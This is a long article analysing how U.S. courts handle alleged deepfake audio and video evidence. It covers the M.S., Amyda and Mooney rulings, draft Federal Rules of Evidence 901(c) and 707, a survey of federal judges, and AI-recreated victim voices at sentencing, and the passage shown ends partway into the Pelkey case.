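Suppose the telephone company has deleted its records by the time the contractor sues, and his client can say only that software might have made the voicemail. Neither can prove much about where the message came from, so the result depends on which of them has to. In 2026 the highest courts of New York and Iowa dealt with this problem in two cases about videos of sexual abuse. In each case the side offering the video could not trace it all the way from the camera to the courtroom, and the other side had little or nothing to suggest that anyone had faked it. New York's court ruled the videos inadmissible, while Iowa's upheld a conviction that relied partly on one.

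### The videos in Matter of M.S.

In February 2022, Erie County asked a Family Court judge to find that a man known as D.K. had abused his partner's daughter, M.S., when she was 14, and that the mother had failed to protect her. The county's only evidence of the abuse was three videos dated May to July 2019. FBI agents investigating the trading of child abuse images had found them on the computer of B.W., a man in Syracuse. B.W. told an agent, though not under oath, that he had hacked into a home security camera and saved some of the footage.

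The FBI agent, Martin Baranski, described how he found the videos and gave them to the state police. State police investigator Gary Mahoney testified that the family's living room matched the one in the videos and that the home contained cameras and objects like those in the footage. The mother had also identified D.K. and M.S. from screenshots. Neither B.W. nor anyone in the household testified. The police had seized D.K.'s cameras and computers, but the county offered no evidence from them.

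D.K.'s lawyer argued that the county could not rule out that the videos had been altered in the years before the FBI found them, and the mother's lawyer said that someone might have "heavily altered" them. M.S. had denied the abuse in a recorded interview, but the Family Court judge watched the recording and concluded that M.S. was afraid to speak honestly. The mother argued for the first time on appeal that the videos showed her real home and family with fabricated scenes of abuse added.

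On February 17, 2026, in *In the Matter of M.S.*, the New York Court of Appeals reversed the finding of abuse by four votes to three. Chief Judge Wilson relied on *People v. Patterson*, a 1999 decision about a tape of a grocery-store robbery. The store's owner had given the tape to the police two weeks after the robbery but died before the trial, and an officer testified that the tape matched the store's layout. The *Patterson* court found that insufficient. Wilson considered the county's evidence even weaker. B.W. had cut his clips from a longer feed and was facing prosecution, and about two and a half years had passed before the FBI found them, compared with two weeks in *Patterson*.

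Wilson also wrote that deepfakes had made matching the details of a room "a more suspect form of authentication". Forgers usually start with real footage of people and places, then change only the part that matters to them. The family's sofa would therefore appear in a fake as well as in a genuine video, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1.

That argument is weaker for details that a forger could not easily copy. Judge Singas, in dissent, pointed out that the police found the objects used in the abuse in D.K.'s locked bedroom, which had no camera. In one video M.S. rubs her arm and D.K. asks whether that is where she "got her shot". The county proved that M.S. had received two vaccinations shortly before the date on that video. B.W. might have learned these details by watching the family for long enough, but it is hard to see why he would have included them in a forgery. Wilson's opinion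 is least convincing here, because he treated the objects in the bedroom as he treated the furniture and did not discuss the vaccinations.

The judges also disagreed about what forgers could do at the time. Singas cited research showing that the best video generators of 2022 produced tiny, poor-quality clips, and concluded that nobody could have fabricated these videos. Wilson answered that free tools for altering videos of real people had been widely available since 2017. Both descriptions are fair, but to swap faces, a forger would have needed suitable footage of other people in the same room and would also have had to imitate both voices. The videos were very probably genuine. Wilson replied that the likelihood of alteration was "beside the point", because the county had to establish reliability and had not.

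### Whether every cry of "deepfake" now requires an expert

Judge Troutman, whose dissent Singas and a third judge joined, feared that an opponent in New York would now only have to suggest that a video might be a deepfake to make the proponent disprove it. An abuser will not authenticate a video of his own crime, and a child should not have to watch it and testify, which leaves experts to authenticate it. Troutman quoted a 2020 article in which Riana Pfefferkorn estimated that only a handful of people were qualified to assess suspected deepfakes and said that they could charge high fees as a result.

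Singas thought the problem would spread well beyond child protection. If a defendant offered a video that supported his alibi and the prosecutor called it a deepfake, the defendant might have to pay for an expert or give up his right not to testify. She preferred the approach of a draft federal rule, under which the party challenging a recording must first offer evidence that it was fabricated with AI.

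Wilson's best answer is that nobody asked Baranski whether he had looked for tampering, what tools he had used, or whether he had any training in finding it. The county's lawyer asked only whether he had noticed anything that led him to believe someone had tampered with the footage, and he said no. Wilson wrote that Baranski might have been able to authenticate the videos, but "we will never know". The county had not tried to get even a written statement from B.W., who had talked to the FBI without a cooperation agreement.

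Wilson added that *Patterson* allows ordinary witnesses as well as experts to authenticate a video, and that circumstantial evidence can still help. The proponent's duty also existed long before deepfakes and does not depend on anyone alleging one. On his account, alleging a deepfake does not create a new obligation to hire an expert. Richard Dollinger, a retired New York judge, reads the decision differently. In *A new wrinkle in video authentication in New York* (2026), he writes that it appears to set a new rule.

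The opinion gives lower courts reason to adopt Dollinger's reading, because Wilson never says what circumstantial evidence would have been enough. Asking Baranski more questions would also have improved the record more than it strengthened the proof that the clips were real. Experiments on voices show that people actively looking for fakes still miss many of them, so an agent's assurance that he had looked hard would not have added much. D.K.'s own cameras might have added more, because an examiner could have checked whether they produced files, time stamps and viewing angles like those in the clips.

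Nobody can run that comparison on the court's copies now, because the Family Court had them destroyed in August 2024, a month after the mother asked for permission to appeal.

### State v. Amyda and Mooney v. State

The technology lawyer Evan Brown (2026) describes the Iowa case in *Claiming deepfake was not enough to get video evidence suppressed*. It began when a woman received a video of someone sexually abusing her while she slept. She recognised her bedroom, clothing and body, and Max Amyda's distinctive hand tattoo. The police never found the device that made the video and could not establish the file's history. A jury convicted Amyda of third-degree sexual abuse.

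Amyda argued that the prosecution needed a witness who had seen the events or could explain how someone had recorded them. He also relied on the best-evidence rule, which generally requires a party to prove a recording's contents with the original or an acceptable copy. His lawyer cited well-known deepfakes but offered no evidence that anyone had manipulated this video.

The Iowa Supreme Court unanimously rejected both arguments on October 9, 2026, in an opinion by Justice Mansfield, as the appeals blog On Brief reports. Iowa's Rule 5.901 has the same low standard as the federal rule, and the woman's testimony about the room, her body and the tattoo met it. On the best-evidence argument, Iowa's Rule 5.1003 usually allows a copy unless there is a genuine question about the original's authenticity, and the court held that Amyda's speculation about AI, without evidence, did not raise one. The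 prosecution still had to authenticate the video first, and if it had lacked a witness to do so, a defendant's silence about fabrication would not have been enough.

Iowa courts have long required little proof from the party offering a recording. In an earlier appeal over altered audio or video files, reported by the Iowa Courts, a defendant named Talley asked for a stricter test from *United States v. McMillan*, a 1974 federal case. That test requires separate proof, for example, that the recording device worked, that its operator was competent and that no one changed the recording. The Iowa Court of Appeals replied that Iowa had declined to adopt the test as early as 1978.

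Maryland's highest court took a similar approach in 2024. Joshua Zimmerman was sitting in his car in Baltimore when someone shot him in the back. He had just seen Christopher Mooney walk past but did not see who fired. A detective got a silent video of the shooting from a local resident with an outdoor camera. Mooney's lawyer objected that "there's no way to know if that video's been altered". But the party offering a video does not have to rule out every possibility that it isn't genuine. Justice Watts (2024), in *Christopher Mooney v. State of Maryland*, held that a reasonable juror could find this one genuine because Zimmerman confirmed what it showed seconds before and after the shooting, and its source had no connection to either man.

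Justice Gould dissented. He argued that someone who wanted to frame Mooney would change as little as possible, perhaps only the gunman's appearance. Zimmerman could then accurately confirm the surrounding seconds without showing that the shooting itself was genuine. Gould was questioning what the prosecution had proved, and did not himself suspect that anyone had altered the video. His argument anticipates Wilson's about the living room, and it also applies to the voicemail in which a contractor inserts one cloned sentence into a genuine message.

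Maryland's test can still keep a video out of evidence. A Maryland appeals court found reversible error in a murder trial because the judge had admitted two surveillance videos without adequate authentication (Arthur, 2025).

### How far the facts explain the split

| | *M.S.* (New York) | *Amyda* (Iowa) | *Mooney* (Maryland) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the video | Clips a hacker said he had saved from a security camera | Unknown device | A local resident's outdoor camera |
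| Main witness to what it showed | An investigator who had visited the home | The woman in the video | The man in the car |
| Opponent's case for alteration | A long gap before the FBI found it | Deepfakes in the news | "No way to know" |
| Test | Proof that it is genuine and that nobody tampered with it | Evidence sufficient to support a finding | Evidence sufficient to support a finding |
| Result | Inadmissible | Admissible | Admissible |

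The origins of the videos do not explain why New York and Iowa reached different results. Erie County knew who had saved its clips and roughly how, while the police in *Amyda* could not trace the file at all.

The difference in witnesses explains more. The woman in Iowa testified about her own body and bedroom, and the defence could question her. No member of the household gave such testimony in New York. But the Iowa woman had slept through the abuse, so she too could confirm only the details around it. If a forger had pictures of her, her room and Amyda's hand, Wilson's objection would apply to her evidence as well.

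Only the criminal conviction survived, though one might expect a criminal court to be more cautious than a court deciding on the care of children. The courts probably split mainly because they applied different legal tests. Iowa's courts would probably have admitted the *M.S.* videos, because a reasonable person could easily have found them genuine. It is harder to say what New York's court would have done with Amyda's video, because under *Patterson* "a witness to the recorded events" can vouch for a video, and the woman was present but asleep.

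### The contractor's voicemail in each state

Long before voice cloning, New York's Court of Appeals required clear and convincing proof that tape recordings were genuine and unaltered (*People v. Ely*, 1986). This is a higher standard than either of the two in Federal Rule of Evidence 104.

The contractor could testify that he had kept the voicemail and never edited it. To show who left it, he would want to say that he recognised his client's voice. *M.S.* did not decide whether such recognition is enough, but Wilson's reasoning suggests it is much like the investigator's recognition of the living room, since a clone copies the real voice. Wilson also cited a 2023 experiment by Andrew Lewis and colleagues, in which people who knew an actor were no better at spotting a deepfake video of him than people who didn't. He used it to question the FBI agent's ability to detect tampering, but it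 is at least as relevant to a witness who claims to know a voice, although the experiment used video.

Details in the message could help show that it is real. If the caller mentions a crack behind the boiler that the client discovered that morning, a stranger with a sample of her voice probably did not make the recording. But the contractor may also have known about the crack, so the detail does not help him if the client says he forged the message. A court weighing private details therefore has to consider who the suspected forger is and what that person knew.

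In Iowa, the contractor's recognition of the voice, together with the details of the job, would probably be enough to get the voicemail admitted. The caller's name alone would not be enough, because the Court of Appeals of Iowa (2015), ruling on a defendant's challenge to a recorded telephone call, quoted the federal committee's note that a speaker's mere assertion of identity is insufficient. To keep the voicemail out, the client would need specific evidence, such as her phone records, rather than a general argument that voices can be cloned. Otherwise, she would have to try to persuade the jury.

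When neither side can trace the message, the contractor is more likely to lose in New York, before the jury hears it, while the client faces the greater risk in Iowa.

### Testing the liar's dividend

Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron, the legal scholars who introduced the term "liar's dividend", expected the dividend to grow as the public learned about deepfakes, because denials that once sounded absurd would become plausible.

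Showing that someone has benefited in court from falsely calling a recording fake would require a genuine recording and a denial that changed the outcome. *M.S.* comes close, because the mother won and the videos were probably real. But nobody called them deepfakes at the trial, and Wilson's comparison with *Patterson* would have counted against the county even if AI had never existed. The case shows more clearly that a genuine recording can fail for lack of proof than that a false claim can succeed.

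In most of the other cases, judges have given little weight to claims of fakery made without evidence. Amyda and Mooney lost, as did Burnley, who blamed a clone but would not deny under oath that he had made the call. The federal courts in *DeMissie* and *Martinez* also refused to act on unsupported claims that someone had altered recordings. In *United States v. Schram* (2025), which Singas cites, a defendant raised the concern that images showed computer-generated children, and a federal appeals court dismissed it as speculation.

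Courts can also limit what an opponent shows the jury. In *United States v. Peterson* (2019), a federal appeals court upheld the exclusion of a general demonstration that people can fake messages. The exclusion makes sense because the demonstration would look the same whether or not the messages in the case were genuine. The contractor's client might instead ask to play a clone of her voice made from the video on her firm's website. That would be more specific, since it would show that a stranger had enough material to imitate her on this voicemail, but it would not show that anyone had done so. A judge could reasonably admit or exclude it.

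Published rulings probably understate the liar's dividend. If a prosecutor drops a charge or a company settles because an expert would cost too much, there is usually no opinion to study. Even a failed claim that a recording is fake can be expensive to answer. Lexipol, a company that writes policies for police departments, responded to *M.S.* by advising officers to document where digital evidence came from and what happened to it, sometimes with expert help. Those precautions could also expose a fabrication like the one in *Mendones*.

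An easier way to discourage false denials is to ask people to make them under oath. In 2023, in a lawsuit over a fatal crash, Tesla would not accept that recordings of Elon Musk's public statements were authentic, partly because he was a frequent subject of deepfakes. A California judge tentatively ordered him to testify about whether he had made the statements. In *M.S.*, the Family Court judge warned the mother that he could hold her silence against her, and she still chose not to testify. This method would not have helped in *Amyda* because it was a criminal case.

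The best-known experiments outside the courts concern politicians. In five survey experiments published in 2024, Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno presented more than 15,000 American adults with real political scandals, then with invented responses in which the politician called the story false. The denials raised support for the politician when people had read about the scandal, but had little effect when they had seen it on video.

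Jurors may behave differently because they hear both sides, may spend days on one recording, and have no reason to believe a building contractor out of party loyalty. Voice recordings also lack the moving face that may have made the politicians' videos hard to deny.

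## The draft federal rule on deepfake evidence

New York's highest court kept three videos out of evidence because the county had not proved them genuine. The Iowa Supreme Court allowed a video, as the state's Court of Appeals had, partly because the defendant had no evidence that anyone had faked it. Under a draft federal rule, a party who claims that generative AI fabricated a recording would first have to offer some evidence of this, and the other side would then have to persuade the judge that the recording was genuine.

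The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules has largely agreed on the substance of draft Rule 901(c), but in May 2026 it chose to hold the draft in reserve. The rule would bind only federal courts, though many states model their rules on the federal ones.

### The clauses of draft Rule 901(c)

Under clause (1), the opponent must present "evidence sufficient to support a finding of fabrication" before the judge looks into the matter. A proponent ordinarily has to meet the same low standard under Rule 901(a) to show that evidence is genuine. In the contractor's case, the client would need enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that the voicemail is a clone, but she would not have to convince the judge. Phone records showing no call from her number would probably be enough, while a general remark that anyone can clone a voice would not.

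Committee members disagreed about how hard this step would be. Elizabeth Shapiro, who represents the Department of Justice, asked how an opponent could make the showing if deepfakes are undetectable. Daniel Capra, the committee's reporter, answered that the opponent could point to circumstances, such as where on a device the file came from. Judge Jesse Furman, the chair, thought the step might be fairly easy, since a defendant could swear that he was not the person in a video.

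Capra replied that the judge would still have to find such a statement sufficient. But a judge applying this low standard does not normally decide whether a witness is telling the truth, so a firm sworn denial from the supposed speaker would often be enough. In civil cases, clause (1) could become mainly a test of whether the opponent will make the claim under oath. Burnley would probably have failed that test. He blamed an AI clone for the recording his neighbour offered, but he declined to swear that the voice was not his.

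Once the opponent has made that showing, the proponent must prove to the judge under clause (2) that the item is more likely than not authentic. An opponent who loses at this stage can still argue to the jury that the recording is fake. Furman compared this to a disputed confession, where the defendant may still tell the jury that the police coerced him after the judge has admitted it.

Clause (3) applies the same test to items that Rule 902 treats as self-authenticating, such as newspapers and certified computer records. Otherwise a party might avoid the higher standard by attaching a certificate.

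Clause (4) requires the opponent to give reasonable notice before trial. Capra considered a fixed deadline of perhaps 30 days but rejected it, because a party may discover signs of a fake at any time. The committee decided that notice does not have to be in writing. Shapiro predicted that judges would routinely excuse criminal defendants from giving notice, since defendants do not want to reveal their strategy and judges are reluctant to make them.

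Clause (5) defines generative AI as a computer system that "emulates the structure and characteristics of input data" to create synthetic content. The wording comes from an October 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

The weakest part of the draft is that it covers only generative AI. In November 2024, the committee was considering a version that covered "potentially fabricated or altered electronic evidence", according to UIC Law Library's *A Deepfake Evidentiary Rule (Just in Case)*. It later narrowed the scope, partly because of a report by the law professor Rebecca Delfino, which Capra quotes in the U.S. Courts agenda book for May 2026. She argued that the broader term "artificial intelligence" would let parties challenge harmless tools, such as a filter that sharpens security footage or a program that transcribes speech.

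Capra also argues that standard tools can more easily detect fakes made without generative AI. That may be true of many altered pictures, but a detector of synthetic speech can miss a sentence spliced together from a person's real words. The client may have strong evidence that she never left the voicemail but not know whether the forger used a cloning program, an editing program or a mimic. If she cannot offer evidence that generative AI was involved, the higher standard does not apply.

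Furman suggested covering every kind of fakery, which would also remove the need for a definition. Capra objected that this would change settled law, for example on authenticating social media posts. A narrower fix would let the opponent show any kind of fabrication but apply the higher standard only to recordings.

### A voicemail that is 40% likely to be genuine

Suppose the contractor testifies that he knows his client's voice. The client swears that she never left the message, and her phone records show no call to him that day. After weighing all the evidence, the judge suspects a clone and thinks there is a 40% chance that the voicemail is genuine.

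Under the present rule, the jury hears the voicemail because a reasonable jury could believe the contractor, whatever the judge's own estimate. A reasonable jury could also believe the client, so she has made the showing in clause (1) of the draft. The contractor would then have to persuade the judge that the voicemail is more likely than not genuine, and since the judge puts that chance at 40%, the voicemail would be excluded.

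| What the client offers | Judge's estimate that it is genuine | Present rule | Draft rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the point that voices can be cloned | 40% | Jury hears it | Jury hears it |
| Sworn denial and phone records | 40% | Jury hears it | Excluded |
| Sworn denial and phone records | 60% | Jury hears it | Jury hears it |

If the voicemail is the contractor's only proof of approval, a jury that shared the judge's doubts would find for the client even if it heard the voicemail, because the contractor has to prove his claim by the same 50% standard. The draft rule would change the result only if the jurors were easier to convince than the judge.

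Excluding the voicemail can also be a mistake. If a judge correctly gives each of 100 voicemails a 40% chance of being genuine, 40 are genuine, and the draft rule would exclude them all. Whether jurors would make fewer mistakes depends on what they listen for. When Barrington and colleagues asked people whether single clips were real, they accepted 39% of the clones and rejected 33% of the real recordings. Jurors with that accuracy would accept about 23 of the 60 fakes and reject about 13 of the 40 genuine messages, for a total of about 36 mistakes, compared with 40 under the draft rule. But jurors who considered only whose voice they heard would accept about 80% of the fakes, or 48 of the 60.

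Real jurors would see the phone records too, so these numbers are only a rough guide. Still, they are some evidence that the draft's benefit is smaller than it first appears, because an opponent who can make the showing in clause (1) can also warn the jury that the voice may be cloned.

The higher standard could do more harm in criminal trials. Suppose a defendant offers a voicemail in which another man seems to confess, and the judge thinks it 40% likely to be genuine. That chance might well give a jury reasonable doubt, but the draft would exclude the message once the prosecution had made its showing. The defendant might then have to argue that the exclusion violated his constitutional right to present a defence. At the May meeting, one member worried about defendants offering deepfakes to discredit cooperating witnesses, and Capra pointed out that the draft would give prosecutors more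 protection than they have now. Neither the minutes nor the draft note discusses honest defendants who have trouble proving that a recording is genuine.

The draft would do little about unsupported claims of fakery made to a jury. Capra criticised the *Martinez* ruling for leaving such an argument to the jury, but no clause in the draft forbids one. The draft note relies instead on judges' existing powers. It cites *Lee v. City of Troy* (2021), in which a federal court in New York set aside a judgment for the defence after the defence lawyer argued, without any basis, that the plaintiff's videos were "manufactured".

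### The survey of federal judges

In January 2026 the Federal Judicial Center surveyed federal trial judges about deepfake challenges. According to its memo in the U.S. Courts agenda book, 931 replied, a response rate of 45%. Fifteen said a litigant had challenged a video, photograph or audio item as a deepfake, 914 said none had, and two skipped the question. Of the 15, ten had seen one challenge, one had seen two, and four had seen three or four, for a total of 24 to 28 challenges in 2024 and 2025.

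| Question | Judges who had met a challenge | Judges who had not |
|---|---|---|
| Did you, or would you, require an initial showing from the challenger? | 8 of 17 said yes (47%) | 745 of 905 said yes (82%) |
| Should the rules change to address deepfake challenges? | 5 of 15 said yes (33%) | 487 of 889 said yes (55%) |

Eight judges required a showing and nine did not. They total 17 rather than 15 because the memo includes the two judges who had skipped the opening question. All 914 judges in the survey received both questions, and the figures of 905 and 889 leave out those who did not answer.

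Judges with experience were less keen on a new rule, but there were only 15 of them, so the gap could easily be due to chance. Of the 679 judges without experience who described the showing they would require, 42% wanted some minimal evidence, such as an affidavit. Another 35% would accept an argument or a good-faith reason for suspicion. The draft requires evidence, so it would be stricter than what many of these judges had in mind.

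The researchers could trace only four of the reported cases. One was *Hernandez*, in which an informant's false material led to an innocent person's indictment. In another, the expert report supporting the challenge came too late for the court to consider. A third concerned a zoomed-in clip, which is not a deepfake. The fourth case's file showed no dispute about evidence. None of the four contains a ruling that explains how to decide whether a recording is fake.

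The committee gave the low number of challenges as a reason to wait. But the survey counted objections, so it would include a false claim that a genuine recording was fake and miss a clone that fooled everyone in the courtroom. It therefore measures how often judges need a procedure for handling accusations, but provides very little evidence of how many fakes go undetected. It also left out state courts, which hear most family disputes. Erica Yew, a California judge, told NBC News that she knew of no central record of deepfakes in court and thought they were much more common than public reports suggested.

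### From 2023 to the Boston symposium

The committee began considering AI in October 2023, according to *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*. It held two symposia and discussed a version of Rule 901(c) in November 2024. It then gave priority to a separate rule on AI output, draft Rule 707, which went out for public comment in August 2025.

Capra had earlier written that there "would be little for Rule 901(c) to do", because he had found no reported cases on deepfakes. By spring 2026 he had found several, including *M.S.* and *Burnley*, and thought there were strong reasons to publish the draft. Even if the committee had published it that summer, the rule could not have taken effect before December 1, 2028.

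At the May 7, 2026 meeting, Shapiro said the draft was not ready and existing rules were adequate. She feared the draft would encourage deepfake claims and force the government to hire experts routinely. Rene Valladares, the federal public defender on the committee, wanted to publish it and learn from the comments. Another member objected that the committee normally publishes rules it is ready to propose, not drafts meant to gather information. The committee did not vote, but it kept the draft on its agenda and arranged to hear from technical experts and trial lawyers in the autumn. Under the usual timetable, a draft published in summer 2027 could take effect in December 2029 at the earliest.

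The Justice Department's position is in some tension with the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which recommended exploring standards like those in the draft. At the meeting, the department said it was working on a survey of administrative law judges, who decide matters such as benefit claims and see many people without lawyers. The department wanted to know whether it mattered if someone forged a document with AI rather than an ordinary word processor.

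The committee scheduled its autumn meeting for October 15 in Boston, according to PolicyRisk's *Evidence Rules Advisors Schedule Boston October Gathering* (2026). Lawyers for Civil Justice, a coalition of companies and defence lawyers, had submitted questions in advance. Its *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee on Evidence* describes the symposium's task as deciding whether the two AI rules were necessary and, if so, how to make them workable for litigants and companies.

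OpenAI warned that courts may have no reliable way to spot deepfakes, and Meta also warned of the difficulties they could cause, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026). A warning from a company that makes such tools deserves attention, but it does not settle the argument over Rule 901(c), because it supports both Capra's view that jurors need protection and Shapiro's reply that a judge would have no better means of detection.

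The symposium has not produced a proposed rule. By early November, officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project, according to Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*. The obstacles included the burden on litigators, the difficulty of defining AI, and the fact that technology changes faster than rules can be made.

### Whether the judge or the jury should decide

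Delfino proposed going further than the committee by having judges, rather than juries, decide whether evidence is authentic, because studies are beginning to show that jurors cannot really detect deepfakes. She told Law360 that the committee had dismissed her proposal "out of hand" (*Courts' 'Wait And See' On Deepfake Rule Gets Mixed Reviews*). The later draft still adopts part of her idea, since the judge would decide authenticity first whenever the opponent has made a showing.

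If the judge's decision were final, a lawyer could not revive a rejected deepfake claim in front of the jury. But nobody at the trial could correct the mistake if the judge admitted a convincing fake. The committee's approach keeps the jury as a second check, but the court then hears the same dispute twice.

Capra argues for involving judges mainly because they will see many disputed recordings and learn from them. The survey gives little support for this so far, because a judge who has seen one challenge in two years gets hardly any practice. Practice also helps only if people find out whether they were right, and Müller and Choong's players soon stopped improving even though they were told after every clip. Judges' main advantage is still that they can look at other evidence before the jury hears the recording.

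Paul Grimm, a retired federal judge, and Maura Grossman, a lawyer and computer science professor, proposed a different second step. As NAPCO's *The End of Reality?* (2025) describes it, the opponent would first have to show that a jury could reasonably find that AI had altered or fabricated the evidence. The proponent would then have to show that the evidence's value as proof outweighs its prejudicial effect on the opponent.

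This gives the judge more freedom than a 50% threshold. A judge might admit the voicemail that is 40% likely to be genuine if other evidence supported it and the jury could treat it cautiously, or exclude one that is 60% likely to be genuine if it would probably dominate the trial. But it is unclear what the judge would be weighing. If the client left the message, the damage to her case is fair, and if she did not, the message has no value as proof of her approval. The balance therefore depends mostly on how likely the voicemail is to be genuine, which the committee's draft addresses directly.

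The law professor Edward Cheng thinks no new rule is necessary. In an essay that Capra quotes at length, he argues that people trusted recordings because good forgeries were rare. If forgeries become common, jurors will trust recordings less and rely instead on the people who vouch for them. Cheng also points out that jurors trust eyewitnesses too much and overestimate their own ability to spot liars, and that courts usually deal with this through cross-examination, experts and occasional jury instructions.

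Capra replies that jurors could be fooled for a long time before their expectations adjust. Even afterwards, he writes, jurors would distrust genuine and fabricated videos equally, and courts would still need to tell them apart. He calls the essay nihilistic because it would let lawyers routinely argue that no recording can be trusted.

"Nihilistic" is unfair to Cheng, since a careful judge applying the draft rule would also look at the source, as Cheng advises. But Capra is right that adjustment has a downside. Müller and Choong found that people had become more suspicious of genuine speech since 2021 without getting better at detecting synthetic speech. If jurors adjust in the same way, a contractor's genuine voicemail will add little to his own testimony.

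Some committee members raised the simpler objection that forgery is an old problem and courts already handle it. They added that knowingly offering a fake is a crime, which deters people. Furman answered that deepfakes are easy to make, hard to detect, and unusually persuasive when jurors can see or hear them. Their persuasiveness is the best reason to treat a recording differently from a forged signature. A juror who has heard what sounds like the client approving the work may find it hard to disregard, even after deciding that she probably never said it.

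### Draft Rule 707 and the output of AI programs

Draft Rule 707 covers evidence that a party openly presents as AI output. One side might offer a detector's score of "86% fake", and the other a report from a voice-matching program. If an expert presents the result, Rule 702 already requires the judge to examine the method. It is less clear what standard applies if the witness is a paralegal who uploaded the file and printed the answer.

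The revised draft of May 2026 would hold such output to the same requirements as expert testimony under Rule 702. The party offering it would ordinarily need an expert to explain to the judge how the system produced the result. In exceptional circumstances, the party could rely on other proof, such as convincing validation studies. Once the judge had admitted the output, the party could present it to the jury without an expert. The draft also requires notice, and exempts facts so well established that a court can accept them without proof.

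Under the draft note, judges would consider whether anyone has validated the system in circumstances similar to the case. That would mean testing the client's detector on telephone voicemails and on clones from recent programs, and testing the contractor's voice-matching program on clones as well as human speakers.

Judges should also ask whether anyone independent of the developer has evaluated the system, and whether the other side can access it. Many detection websites would have trouble meeting both criteria, and a chatbot probably would too. NewsGuard, which rates news sources, showed three leading chatbots 20 AI-generated videos without watermarks, and the chatbots failed to identify them as AI-generated between 78% and 95% of the time. That was a small test of video, and the companies have since released newer models, but a lay witness could still present a chatbot's answer in court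 as if it were a finding.

Rule 707 would also settle how far a party can rely on Rule 901(b)(9), which sets only a low standard for proving that a system is accurate. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Report to the Standing Committee* (2025) called for the note to explain how the two rules fit together. Under the revised note, output that satisfies Rule 707 automatically satisfies Rule 901(b)(9), but satisfying Rule 901(b)(9) alone is not enough. The evidence scholar Edward Imwinkelried has urged the committee to abolish Rule 901(b)(9).

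Draft Rule 707 covers evidence presented at trial, but the dispute under draft Rule 901(c) would normally take place before trial. It is therefore unclear whether the client could use an unexplained detector score to make her initial showing. If she could, a single false alarm from a website could force the proponent of a genuine recording to meet the higher standard. The committee could prevent this by also applying Rule 707's standards to scores used in the initial showing.

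Of 59 written comments on the original version of Rule 707, 3 supported it without reservation, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it. Many commenters thought the term "machine-generated evidence" was too broad, and the revised draft refers to AI instead. Some wanted to wait, while the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association said that parties were already offering AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases. The committee would have to publish the rule again in its revised form before adopting it, and in May it postponed that decision along with the one on Rule 901(c).

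### Duties on lawyers, bench cards and Canadian law

A Louisiana law in force since August 2025 requires lawyers to use reasonable diligence to verify that evidence is authentic before they offer it. The contractor's lawyer might have to ask for the original voicemail and the phone company's records instead of accepting a file by email. Such checks catch some fakes before they reach a judge, even when the opponent can't afford an expert. But the duty does not cover people who represent themselves, like the plaintiffs in *Mendones*, and a diligent lawyer may still mistake a good clone for a real voice.

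Other states are not as far along. One article in the U.S. Courts agenda book describes efforts to make policy on deepfake evidence as under way in California, New York and Texas, but it mentions no finished rule.

The Canada Evidence Act already sets a threshold for electronic documents much like the one in Rule 901(a). The party offering a document must produce evidence capable of supporting a finding that the document is what it appears to be. Guidance from the Canadian Judicial Council can help judges apply that threshold but cannot raise it, because Parliament set it by statute. *Deepfake evidence risks developing faster than Canada's rules* (Mach, 2026) reports that lawyers there expect more deepfakes and more accusations that real evidence is fake.

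Judges can also ask better questions without waiting for a new rule. The National Center for State Courts and the Thomson Reuters Institute have published two bench cards, which are short checklists for use in court. Thomson Reuters distinguishes between acknowledged AI evidence, such as an accident reconstruction, and unacknowledged AI evidence, which someone presents as genuine. When judges suspect that evidence is unacknowledged AI, the guidance suggests asking where it came from, who had access to it, whether anyone changed it and what other evidence supports it.

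Such questions matter most when the person whose voice is on the recording is not in court. Scott Schlegel, a Louisiana appeals judge, told NBC News that his wife could clone his voice, make a threatening message and take it to any courthouse. "The judge will sign that restraining order," he said. Judges often issue emergency orders after hearing only one side, so no opponent would be present to make the showing that draft Rule 901(c) requires. A judge with a checklist could at least ask to see the phone that received the message and schedule an early hearing for the man accused of leaving it.

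## Recreated voices of murder victims at sentencing

Draft Rule 901(c) addresses disputes over whether a recording is fake. In two recent sentencing cases, everyone in court knew that software had produced the victim's voice, and the dispute was over whose statement it was.

In Arizona, a judge watched an AI version of a dead man speak words his sister had written. An appeals court threw out the defendant's sentence in September 2026. In Utah, prosecutors wanted a jury to hear a murdered woman's real testimony in a clone of her voice, but they dropped the plan in November 2026 before the judge ruled.

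Such material is easy to authenticate, since a sister, for example, can show that she used AI to make a video of her brother. The Federal Rules of Evidence mostly do not apply at sentencing anyway, and Mondaq's *Should AI Allow Victims to Address a Sentencing Court From the Dead* notes that evidence standards are more relaxed there than at trial.

### Who speaks in a victim impact statement

A victim impact statement describes the harm a crime did, for the judge or jury choosing the sentence. When the victim is dead, relatives usually give it. Arizona law counts close relatives, including siblings, as victims too, so they speak about their own loss as well as the person who died. The Arizona Court of Appeals docket for *State v. Horcasitas* lists three people, by their initials, as crime victims with their own lawyer.

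In *Payne v. Tennessee* (1991), the US Supreme Court allowed victim impact evidence even when a jury is deciding whether to impose the death penalty. Justice O'Connor wrote that it can give "a quick glimpse of the life" that the defendant chose to end. A post on Libertarian Guide, *Should a Killer's Victim Be Able to "Speak" at a Sentencing*, argues that an AI-generated statement serves the same purpose and is close to technologies courts already accept.

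Victims in Arizona do not have to disclose their statements in advance, and the defence may respond to the statements but cannot cross-examine the victims. The family's lawyer in the Arizona case said victims there may use any digital format, according to York, Yamat and Govindarao in *AI-generated video gave victim a voice at his killer's sentencing in Arizona*.

Relatives at sentencing hearings have long told judges what the dead person would have wanted. A judge who hears a sister say "he would have forgiven you" knows this is her opinion, and can consider how well she knew her brother and how grief may have affected her memory of him.

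### The video of Christopher Pelkey

In November 2021, Christopher Pelkey, a 37-year-old army veteran, got out of his car at a red light and walked towards Gabriel Horcasitas, who had honked at him. Horcasitas shot him in the chest. A jury found Horcasitas guilty, but a court set the verdicts aside because prosecutors had withheld text messages from Pelkey's phone. A second jury convicted Horcasitas of manslaughter, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Victim Video Voids Arizona Manslaughter Sentence* (2026), which quotes the later appeal ruling at length.

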